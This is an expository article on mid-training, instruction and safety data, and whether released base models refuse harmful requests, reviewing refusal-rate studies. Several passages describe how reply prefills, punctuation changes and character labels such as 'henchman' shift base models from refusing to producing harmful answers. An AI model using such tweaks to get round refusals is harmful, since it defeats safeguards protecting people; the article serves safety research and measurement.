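# Instruction and safety data in mid-training, and what counts as a base model

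## What a base model is and where mid-training fits

A base model is a language model that its developer releases as the product of pretraining, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Researchers often use base models as a baseline for comparison with chatbots, assuming that a base model learned all its behavior from ordinary text. Some base models decline harmful requests, and if that assumption holds, they learned to refuse from web text, before any safety training.

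The assumption has become hard to defend because many developers now add a shorter stage, called mid-training, near the end of pretraining. In this stage the model trains on curated data that includes mathematics and code, often question-answer pairs and dialogues, and sometimes examples of refusal. Developers usually still call the result a base model. Frontier models now go through such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), but developers have published little about how they build it.

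### From next-token prediction to a released model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, write the training objective as the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually come next. For one text of $T$ tokens and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

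$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights batch by batch to lower the average, called the "loss". Every token counts equally, and the formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or harm.

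A model with only this training continues documents. After "How do I pick a lock?" it may write an answer, another question from the same imagined forum, or an advertisement for a locksmith. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that reproduces this pattern will answer a quiz question wrongly while doing what its training rewarded.

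Post-training changes what the model is trained to produce. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on requests paired with good responses. Preference training often comes next and teaches the model to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, often follows. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each step. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a base checkpoint for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B, followed by one each for SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

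Supervised fine-tuning differs from pretraining less than its separate name suggests. According to Chan and colleagues, the model is still trained to predict the next token. The developer supplies request-response pairs, wraps them in fixed markers, and computes the loss only on the response. If the developer moves the same pairs into mid-training and computes the loss on every token, the model also learns to predict the request, but it is still trained to produce the response.

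### The learning rate, and why good data comes late

Each training step moves the weights a little, and the learning rate sets how far. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, introduced a schedule that many developers have since adopted, warmup-stable-decay. The rate climbs in a straight line to a peak, stays there for most of training and then falls. If the fall is a straight line too, down to zero, and the peak is $r$, the rate at step $n$ is

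$$r \cdot \min\left(\frac{n}{a},\; 1,\; \frac{c-n}{c-b}\right)$$

where the warmup ends at step $a$, the decay starts at step $b$ and training ends at step $c$. Hu and colleagues themselves used an exponential decline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the warmup at 1 to 5% of all steps and the decay at the last 10 to 20%. Another name for the decay phase is annealing.

Hu and colleagues found that once the learning rate began to fall, the weights moved less, yet the loss dropped much faster than before. They proposed saving scarce, high-quality data, including SFT data, for this point. Such data resembles what users will eventually ask, and a small dataset spread over all of pretraining would have to be repeated many times.

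They tested the idea on a model with 2.4 billion parameters. One copy went through the decay phase on ordinary pretraining data and another on a mix enriched with high-quality text and SFT data. Both then had the same SFT stage of 4 billion tokens. The enriched copy scored 50.9 against 44.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 42.3 against 27.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a smaller model, doubling SFT from 6 to 12 billion tokens left MMLU at 47.9, while an enriched decay phase brought it to 49.6. The enriched mix also contained new ordinary text, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the instructions. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to isolating their effect by comparing two decay runs that differ only in a 7% share of instruction data, which added about 7 points on MMLU.

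There is also a theoretical argument for saving the best data for the end of training. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats low quality as noise in what the model has to learn. In its analysis, the final error has one part that shrinks as training continues and another that accumulates noise, and noise that enters earlier has less effect on the final error. With a constant learning rate and batch size, the cleanest data therefore belongs at the end.

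Saving the best data for the end has a drawback when the learning rate is falling, because the model then sees that data when each token changes the weights least. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this by training a 630-million-parameter model on mathematics after pretraining it on web text. When the rate fell throughout this second stage, mixing in the mathematics earlier worked better than saving it all for the end. Saving it worked better when the rate was constant. In all 19 sweeps, the lowest loss came from keeping the rate high after the new data was introduced and lowering it only near the end of training.

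So the habit of saving good data for the decay phase is partly justified, though the best timing is still disputed. Anyone tracing a behaviour to its source needs to know when the data appeared in training as well as how much of it there was. MiniCPM's decay phase covered about 20 billion tokens, after a stable phase of about a trillion. A set of dialogues confined to the decay phase would be a very small percentage of the whole corpus.

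### Instructions, refusals and templates

Instruction data is text in which a response follows a request. For example, the request might be "Name two rivers in Germany" and the response "The Rhine and the Elbe." It includes question-answer pairs and longer dialogues.

Safety data consists of examples written or selected to teach safe behaviour. A developer might pair the question "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" with the answer "I can't help with that. Poisoning an animal is cruel and illegal, and a mediator may be able to help with the barking."

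A refusal is a response that declines a request, whether the response is in a dataset or generated by a model. For example, a model refuses if a user asks how to get into a stranger's email account and it writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's account." If it writes five more questions about email instead, it has failed to answer but has not refused.

A chat template is the set of fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. In the rivers example, one marker would come before the user's question and another before the assistant's answer.

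Safety data can be harder to spot than the invented example suggests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide a typical safety response into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instruction pairs and 256 safety examples. The model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, whether the safety examples included both parts or only the rationales. A search of a training corpus for apologetic phrases would miss the rationale-only examples.

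### What developers mean by mid-training

The term "mid-training" has no settled meaning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found developers using it for the addition of multilingual and long documents, for controlled shifts in the data, and for annealing with a new data mix. They define it as the stage between general pretraining and post-training. This stage keeps the next-token objective and uses curated data blends, often including instruction data, to strengthen chosen skills while preserving general ones. They expect it to prepare the model for post-training. They also report, from earlier experiments, that instruction data amounting to about 1% of training samples noticeably reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later.

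*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines mid-training more loosely, as any intermediate phase between training stages. In this usage, the phase is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Its data is more specialised than the pretraining corpus but still includes general text, unlike in continued pretraining, where a developer switches entirely to the new domain.

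Liu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters pretrained on web text. At the largest size, a mix with 20% code cut the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and a mix with 12% mathematics cut the loss on school mathematics from 0.942 to 0.851. Models that kept some general text in the mix did better on the target task than models switched fully to code or mathematics, and in most comparisons they also retained more general ability. A mix with 80% code worked best when it started early and did harm when it started late.

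Their result for instructions is less expected. A 5% share of FLAN, a broad collection of tasks with answers, changed the loss after fine-tuning by at most 0.002 on any of four target datasets. That seems to conflict with the survey's claim about 1%, though the two concern different outcomes. Neither measures how the model responds to requests at release, before any fine-tuning, which is when the question of refusal in base models arises. Instruction data could still have a large effect at that stage, even if it has almost none after fine-tuning.

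Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to the same tokens before mid-training, after mid-training, and in its final version after reinforcement learning. The probabilities were far from the final version's before mid-training and much closer afterwards. Some of that closeness arises because the final version was trained from the mid-trained one. Even so, much of the change from raw pretraining to the finished model had already happened by the base checkpoint.

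### "Base" as a release label

"Base model" refers to a point in a release process, and none of these definitions specifies what data the model has been trained on by then. The released OLMo 2 7B and 13B base models are merges of several mid-training runs (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026), so a researcher who downloads one gets a model from the end of mid-training. Hu and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting supervised fine-tuning as one of the three training stages of the MiniCPM "base model".

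Many researchers still use "base model" to describe the data a model was trained on. Chan and colleagues define base models as models pretrained on unlabelled corpora only, and they do not expect chat-template markers to appear in pretraining data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes base models as "pretrained-only". Kim and Kim chose the base versions of four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) to "minimize confounding effects from prior instruction tuning".

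The choice of checkpoint is reasonable for their main purpose, which is to compare several ways of writing safety examples. Every comparison starts from the same checkpoint, so any instruction data used earlier in its training is common to all of them. A claim about how much the model learned from the 256 safety examples would be riskier. If mid-training had included refusals, the examples might have revived a pattern the model had already learned, which can take very few examples.

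In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), the pretraining lead at Arcee AI, argues that the idea of a base model as a reflection of the human internet no longer fits. By his figures, web text made up roughly 85% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but makes up 15% of the mix for the recent MAI-Thinking-1. He also says that question-and-answer chat data, once confined to post-training, is moving back into pretraining, and that the usual stage names get "a bit muddy". The falling share of web text is weaker evidence than it looks, because code and scientific material can replace web pages without adding any dialogue. MAI-Thinking-1's developer, for example, deliberately excluded text from other language models. The chat data in pretraining, for which Singh's example is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is much more directly relevant to refusal.

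### Three meanings of "before safety tuning"

The statement that refusal exists before safety tuning can mean any of these:

- The model refuses before the stage that its developer calls post-training.
- The model refuses before it has seen any example written to teach refusal.
- The model refuses without having seen any text that a chatbot produced.

Anyone who can download a base checkpoint can test whether refusal precedes post-training. Suppose a developer adds ten thousand harmful requests paired with refusals to the mid-training data and releases the result as a base model. A researcher who measures a high refusal rate in that model would correctly conclude that refusal preceded post-training, but it would still have come from safety data. To rule out safety data as the source, a researcher would need to know what was in the data mix, which can't be determined from the refusal rate.

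Chatbot text can enter a training corpus without the developer choosing to include it. People post their conversations with assistants online, including stock refusals, and web crawls collect the pages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic testing and is free of its contamination. It warns that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral. Without knowing what is in those corpora, we cannot tell whether chatbot refusals shaped the models.

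Evidence that a model refuses before post-training therefore does not show that its corpus contained deliberate safety data, or that it contained chatbot text. A corpus can also have one without the other, since paid annotators can write refusals by hand, and a corpus without deliberate safety data can still hold thousands of pasted chatbot conversations. Human writing has refusals too, such as a pharmacist on a forum who will not tell a stranger the lethal dose of a drug. To show that a model learned to refuse from such writing, a researcher has to know that the corpus contained neither safety data nor chatbot text, or train a model on a corpus without them.

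## Tests of whether released base models refuse

Researchers can test whether a base model refuses by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. In September 2024, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, started a dispute over what such a count means. The post, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), reported that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, and this result suggested that they start earlier. Commenters asked whether the three models counted as base models for the purposes of this argument.

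### The original experiment

Kissane and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta, along with a chat version of each (Vicuna 7B v1.1 for LLaMA 1). They gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token, so each model had one reply per request. They counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". They also read replies by hand, because a model can appear to comply while writing nothing useful.

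Phrase matching suits chat models, which open their refusals in very few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models vary their wording more, and Kissane and colleagues expected their list of phrases to miss some refusals.

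Choosing a prompt was harder, because a chat model expects its chat template but a base model may never have seen one. To the researchers' surprise, the Qwen template worked on Qwen's base model, so they kept it. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so they changed the reply's label from "model" to "assistant" and put colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1 they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels. They left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes an AI assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", because they did not want the base model to pick up its behaviour from the prompt.

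With these prompts, the base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat versions refused 90% and 3%. The two newer base models, whose developers disclosed little about their pretraining data, did not raise the average for harmful requests. LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of them, which leaves an average of roughly 47% for the other two.

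Qi and colleagues published figures of this kind before Kissane and colleagues, who added a credit to them after posting. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 judged the replies to the 330 requests. It rated 68.6% of replies from the Llama-2-7B base model and 85.4% of those from the Gemma-7B base model as harmful, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions. The remaining 31.4% and 14.6% of base-model replies may not all be refusals, because off-topic replies and gibberish are harmless too. Since the published figures do not show that these base models refuse, Kissane and colleagues based that claim on correspondence with the author.

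### The objection, and a check on Pythia

One commenter had seen similar behaviour in other so-called base models and suspected that developers had given them some safety fine-tuning before release. The commenter suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. Lawrence Chan pointed out that modern pretraining corpora are often filtered or partly synthetic. Commenters also quoted the developers' reports, which describe instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining and safety filtering in Gemma 2's. The Qwen model in the experiment was Qwen2's predecessor, Qwen 1.5, so the commenters were guessing about its pretraining data.

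One reply held that instruction data near the end of training changes little, since the model still learns to predict the next word on the internet. The answer, which seems right, was that nobody disputed the training objective, but private instruction examples and synthetic text don't come from the internet. A developer can teach a model to refuse using next-token prediction alone, so the objective doesn't show where a refusal came from.

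The authors replied that LLaMA 1 7B "definitely seems" to be a pure base model and agreed that the other two were less transparent. They added a limitation to the post, saying they had learned only after publishing that modern pretraining data may be filtered or contain synthetic text, which could blur the line between base and chat models.

The thread also reports that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, and often wrote nonsense, when the prompt used plain user and assistant labels. When Vicuna's system prompt was added before the request, it refused 100%. One reader said this changed their mind somewhat, but could find no examples of such a refusal in the Pile, the public corpus on which EleutherAI trained Pythia.

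The 100% figure is the hardest in the thread to interpret. It comes without a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, and a model that refused everything would also score 100%. The 13% figure is somewhat more informative because the plain prompt doesn't describe how an assistant behaves.

### What the dates rule out

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Meta's web scrapes for LLaMA 1 all date from before that month, and according to Kissane and colleagues, the other sources, such as GitHub and books, made up less than 10% of the mix and were unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. The Pile is older still, and Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues used in their experiment, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022. A model can therefore learn to refuse without being trained on ChatGPT transcripts. One commenter had guessed that safety filtering explained the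 refusals, but withdrew this as a general explanation because of LLaMA 1.

This result is important, but it shows only that a base model can learn to refuse from older text, as LLaMA 1 did. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may have learned to refuse from another source. Two models can refuse equally often for different reasons, and there are hints of this in the replies. Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read like a chat model's. Those from LLaMA 1 were short and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat version, moralised at length. The activations of LLaMA 1 and Vicuna also matched less well than those of the newer base and chat pairs.

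Chatbot text or safety data in the newer training mixes would explain the difference in style, but so would a difference in ability. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a weaker model might write cruder refusals regardless of its training data. Kissane and colleagues raised both possibilities but could not choose between them, because their experiment included only one model from before ChatGPT.

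The dates rule out ChatGPT output, but a crawl from 2022 could still contain customer-service scripts, transcripts of older voice assistants, and fiction about robots that will not harm people. Several commenters thought such text would be enough to produce refusals, because a base model predicts likely continuations and a refusal is a likely response when somebody asks an assistant for something harmful.

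### Incompetent refusals

In many replies, the older models decline a request without objecting to it. Kissane and colleagues call a reply an "incompetent refusal" if the model declines by claiming that it does not understand or cannot help. For example, a model asked for a phishing email might write, "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that." The researchers introduced the term for replies that LLaMA 1 gave when they altered its activations, but the model also gave such replies frequently without any intervention. Pythia gave some under the Vicuna system prompt.

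One of the authors later suggested, after a discussion with Achyuta Rajaram, that base models refuse because people on the internet very often write that they are sorry, can't help and don't know how. If so, the models have learned how people respond to questions they can't answer, but not necessarily that some requests should be refused because they are harmful.

Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal whether the model objects to harm or fails to understand the question. "I'm sorry, but that would be illegal" and "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question" both begin with "I'm sorry". If half of LLaMA 1's refusals were of the second kind, it would have refused on grounds of harm about 25% of the time, and the comparison with Vicuna, which gave long explanations, would look rather different.

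The harmless requests partly control for this problem. The three base models refused 3% of them on average, so no single model can have refused more than about 10%. LLaMA 1 therefore refused harmful requests at least five times as often as harmless ones, so its claims of ignorance were not random. But the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and were probably easier than harmful requests such as writing working malware. A model that claims inability whenever a task is hard would also refuse more of the harmful requests.

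A better control uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, another public test set, has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer base models on them. Llama-3-8B refused 0.8% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 5.2%, so alarming words alone rarely make these models refuse. XSTest is only a partial control because its safe prompts match harmful requests in wording but not in difficulty. The older models, which produced most of the incompetent refusals, would need the same test.

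### Why a few words can change the rate

The jump from 13% to 100% in Pythia came from one added sentence or two, and Kissane and colleagues warned readers not to put much weight on exact rates for this reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), contains a simple formula that helps to explain such jumps. It divides a reply into its opening and its continuation. For a given prompt,

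$$P(\text{reply}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{continuation, given the opening})$$

A model can refuse more often because it is more likely to open with words such as "I cannot", or because it is more likely to keep refusing after that opening. Qi and colleagues tested the second possibility by writing the first words of the reply and letting the base model continue. Starting the reply with "I cannot" lowered the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 16.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 8.7% for Gemma-7B. Starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the share to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and 1.0% for Gemma-7B.

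Qi and colleagues explain that people who write "I cannot" do not usually go on to do the thing, and a model learns this pattern from any large body of text. If so, most base models can already finish a refusal once they start one, and their refusal rate depends mainly on how often they start. Making "I'm sorry" slightly more likely as an opening can then raise that rate a lot.

Greedy decoding makes the effect larger. If "I" (the start of "I cannot") has a probability of 0.30 as the first token and "Sure" has 0.32, the model will comply every time. If a small edit to the prompt swaps the two numbers, it will refuse every time, although the probabilities have hardly changed. When many of the 100 requests have first-token probabilities this close, one edit can change the outcome for a large share of them at once.

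Wang and colleagues tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, on XSTest and supplied the opening of each reply. When the reply opened with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", 0.2% of the replies to unsafe requests were harmful. When they changed only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay", 42.4% were harmful. When the reply opened with "I'm sorry", the model refused safe requests as well, including one about stopping a Python process.

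The label on the reply can matter in a similar way. A commenter on the 2024 post remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant", which would be easy to test. All three prompts in the original experiment used the word "assistant", and for Gemma the researchers had added it themselves. The 48% therefore measures what these models predict an assistant would write, and other characters might refuse less.

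### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments found refusals in more base models, though at different rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used phrase matching to count refusals of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99% of the harmful requests, and Meta's fully post-trained version refused 98%. Yu and colleagues found that three other base models refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests from BeaverTails.

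*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) found refusal at the low end of the range for base models. Labunets used 60 AdvBench prompts and counted refusals with WildGuard, a model that classifies replies. The base checkpoint, OLMo-2-0425-1B, showed "little refusal behavior", while all four later checkpoints in the same family refused nearly every prompt. OLMo-2-0425-1B has about one billion parameters and is a different model from the 7B model in the same OLMo 2 generation and from Olmo 3.

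| Base model | Harmful requests | Share refused | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 100 from JailbreakBench | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, plain labels | Not specified | 13% | Comment on the post by Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
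| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B | 60 from AdvBench | "Little" | Labunets |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the choice of requests alone can change the results. Yu and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it was 34% on HarmBench, another public set, and 7.5% on AdvBench. For Llama-3-8B, it was 50% on HarmBench and 53% on AdvBench. Llama 3's rate was therefore about seven times Qwen2.5's on AdvBench, but only about one and a half times on HarmBench.

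The Mistral figure has a different weakness. Yu and colleagues switched to Mistral's instruction-tuned version in later experiments because the base model "does not reliably follow the instruction format". If the base model often fails to treat prompts as requests, it has fewer chances to refuse, so its 16% refusal rate may understate how often it would refuse prompts it interpreted as requests.

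The same doubt applies to the OLMo result. Labunets used chat formatting to measure post-trained models and describes no separate prompt for the base checkpoint. If that checkpoint also received the chat template, it may have produced repetition or nonsense, as Gemma 2's base model did with Gemma's template. In that case, the fact that it rarely refused would not show whether it was willing to help.

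Taken at face value, the OLMo result still counts against the idea that base models in general refuse about half of harmful requests. It conflicts much less with the Pythia result. A model that refuses 13% of the time would refuse about eight prompts out of 60, and a researcher comparing that with nearly 60 out of 60 might well describe it as little refusal. Small size alone doesn't explain the low rate, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has half as many parameters and its base version refused in the style of a chatbot. The main remaining candidates are the data and the prompt, but this comparison can't separate their effects because both differ between the two models.

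Some later papers repeat the finding without its original caveat. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports that a base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, which handles images and text, refused to write a fake product review. Citing the 2024 post, the paper says the model refused despite having had no specialised alignment. The example is a single reply to a single prompt. More importantly, the paper's only stated reason for saying the model had no alignment training is that it was released as a base model. Yu and colleagues likewise describe Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral base models as "pretrained-only", which is correct about the release stage but leaves open what the pretraining data contained.

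### What a refusal rate can settle

When the data mix is unknown, a refusal rate cannot show whether the refusals came from safety data. It does show that a model can refuse before post-training, as Kissane and colleagues correctly claimed, and how much post-training adds. In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 21% to 98%. Commenters on the 2024 post noted that researchers who test models for dangerous abilities need to notice refusals, because a model that declines a task may look incapable of it. This applies to base models whatever the source of the refusals.

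The wording of a model's refusals is better evidence of their source than how often it refuses. People rarely begin a sentence with "As an AI", so a base model that does so under a neutral prompt was probably trained on chatbot text or text written for a chatbot. This evidence is weaker if the prompt mentions an AI assistant, since the model may be continuing that role. Handling a chat template smoothly, as Qwen 1.5 did, is similar evidence, although a capable model might work out the format from the prompt alone.

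A base model may have been trained to refuse even if its refusals contain no stock apology. Kim and Kim's fine-tuning experiment showed that explanations of what is wrong with a request can teach a model to refuse without such an apology. A developer who used similar examples could produce a base model whose refusals read like thoughtful forum posts. Phrase matching would miss many of these refusals, and a reader who noticed them might think the model had learned them from ordinary people's writing.

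A more informative behavioural test would compare checkpoints of the same model saved just before and just after mid-training, using identical prompts and a matched set of harmless requests. If the refusal rate rose sharply between them, something in mid-training would have caused the increase. A researcher would still have to examine the developer's data mix to tell whether the cause was safety data, ordinary dialogue or a better grasp of what a request is.

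## How instruction and safety text reaches base models

A base model learns to refuse from its training text, and refusals can get into that text in several ways. People refuse each other in ordinary writing, and web pages crawled after November 2022 contain chatbot transcripts. Developers use chat models to write or rewrite training text. Many developers add instruction data before they release a base checkpoint, and some add safety data. Filtering can also increase the share of refusals in the training text by removing other material.

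These six sources would leave different traces. For each source, the table lists the traces to expect if it were the only one present and the change to the training data that would exclude it.

| Source of refusals | Expected wording | Expected rate | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refusing each other | Short, often a claim of ignorance, with no mention of being an AI | Low to moderate, and dependent on the character in the prompt | Remove such exchanges from the corpus |
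| Chatbot transcripts on web pages | Stock openings such as "As an AI language model" | Higher with later crawls | Use only pages crawled before November 2022 |
| Text written by chat models | The phrasing and sensitive topics of the model that wrote it | Higher with a larger synthetic share | Train on the human originals |
| Instruction data | Helpful answers, plus any refusals the data happens to contain | May rise or fall | Withhold the instruction data |
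| Safety data | The phrasing of the safety examples | High on the topics they cover | Withhold the safety data and keep the other instructions |
| Filtering | Human phrasing, with vague answers on the removed topics | Moderate, with fewer harmful answers even where refusals don't increase | Train on the unfiltered corpus |

Most corpora combine several of these sources, so the wording of a single refusal rarely reveals its source. Developers' reports are more helpful because they show which sources a corpus contains and sometimes how large they are.

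### Ordinary refusals and chatbot transcripts

Ordinary refusals are the hardest to exclude because they are common and unlabeled. For example, a locksmith on a forum might refuse to explain a lock without proof of ownership, or someone might answer a question with "no idea, sorry". Removing all of these would probably also damage the model's ability to handle conversation. A more practical test is to measure how often an early checkpoint refuses, when it has been trained on little besides human writing. If it rarely refuses and the released base model often does, ordinary refusals alone were not enough to produce the behavior. LLaMA 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, is still the best evidence that they can be enough.

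Web pages crawled before chatbots were widely used should contain few chatbot transcripts, but recent corpora include later crawls. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources for NVIDIA's base model with 31.6 billion parameters. NVIDIA also used Reddit data, in which people refuse each other's requests and post chatbot replies.

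Archives outside the web crawl have the same problem. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium built on the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano. Its training data includes 193 million newspaper and trade-press articles from 2010 to 2025, and the later ones presumably quote chatbots. Given these dates, nobody can rule out that either model was trained on chatbot text, but the dates don't show how much.

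### Text that chat models write

Crawl dates stop working as a control once a developer has a modern chat model rewrite old pages, because the wording is new even though the facts may be a decade older than ChatGPT. NVIDIA took pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from 2013, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrase them using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

This process can add refusals to the data by accident. If a developer asks a chat model to rephrase a page about explosives, the model may answer "I can't help with that", and the reply becomes a pretraining document unless somebody filters it out. NVIDIA had a similar problem when it used another Qwen model to translate post-training data, and had to remove samples in which the model "explicitly stated its inability to translate". NVIDIA describes this filter only for the translated data, so the description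 doesn't show how many such replies remained in the rewritten web pages.

A chat model can also pass on attitudes that the developer never asked for. NVIDIA found that some models had written reasoning in its post-training data that promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed these examples by searching for phrases such as "our values". Reluctance to discuss certain topics could spread in the same way. The rewriting model might leave out the dangerous steps on a page without refusing, and the new model would then see fewer complete answers to harmful questions.

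Developers also reuse each other's synthetic text. Droste and colleagues took rewritten pages from NVIDIA's public dataset, and these make up 9.2% of the pool for Soofi S's first training phase. They added reasoning examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and a translated set with answers from a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Patterns in Qwen's output could therefore reach Soofi S, a German base model, through an American company's dataset. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes pretraining text synthesised by its own earlier Qwen models.

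To isolate the effect of rewriting, a researcher could train one model on the original pages and another on the rewritten ones. A third model, trained on the same pages rewritten by a different chat model, would be even more informative. If the second and third models differed in what they refused, the difference would have come from the chat models that rewrote the pages, not from the pages' subject matter.

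### Instruction data under several names

Alibaba's report on Qwen2 also describes instruction data in pretraining, but NVIDIA gives more detail about what it used. The pretraining corpus for Nemotron 3 Nano includes datasets in the style of supervised fine-tuning for code, mathematics and science, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the answers. According to Droste and colleagues, instruction and reasoning data made up 14.6% of NVIDIA's first phase and 29.4% of its second. Most of this data covers technical subjects, where a model seldom has reason to refuse. General instructions made up only 0.2% of the first phase and 0.4% of the second, but that is still about 50 billion of the 25 trillion tokens.

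NVIDIA applied its chat template only after pretraining. The base model could therefore have been trained on billions of tokens of requests and responses and still respond poorly to the template, so a nonsensical reply to a chat template doesn't show that a base model was trained without instruction data.

The annealing pool for Soofi S contains more instruction-style data than its category labels suggest. The main text of the report by Droste and colleagues puts supervised fine-tuning data at 8.5% of the pool. Such datasets add up to 14.7% in the detailed data list, because the main text counts many mathematics and science sets as "reasoning". Another 11.1% of the pool consists of web passages followed by model-generated questions and answers, which the report counts as web text. A further 3.8% consists of questions, answers and teaching dialogues about programming, which it counts as code.

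Together these make up about 30% of the pool, more than three times the headline figure. This is an upper estimate of the request-and-response text, because the web documents also contain the passages the questions are about. A researcher who looked only at the "SFT" category would still miss most of the request-and-response text.

The first phase of Soofi S's training already drew on a pool with 1.57 trillion tokens of fine-tuning data, or 6.8% of the total. Comparing checkpoints from before and after annealing would show what the annealing mix added, but the earlier checkpoint would already have been trained on instructions. A researcher would have to retrain from the start to exclude them.

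The effect of instruction data on the refusal rate is hard to predict. A model that has seen many answered questions is more likely to recognise a harmful prompt as a request, and may comply more often. But even general chat data that was not chosen for safety can contain refusals. For Nemotron 3 Nano's post-training, NVIDIA took prompts from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and had newer chat models write the responses. Some users in such collections ask for harmful things, and the newer models would have declined many of those requests.

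Droste and colleagues put two of NVIDIA's chat datasets, about 9 billion tokens in total, into the annealing pool. If NVIDIA built them as it describes, they probably include refusals. Together they are about 150 times the size of the dataset labelled as safety data, so withholding only the labelled dataset might leave most of the refusals in the pool.

### Poolside's chat mix and its base checkpoint

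Poolside, a company that develops coding models, has a mid-training stage that comes after the base checkpoint, so its chat data does not reach the base model. Poolside classes this stage as the first part of post-training. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the stage uses about 60 billion tokens, of which 30% is general chat, 30% is coding and agent data, and 40% is logic and reasoning.

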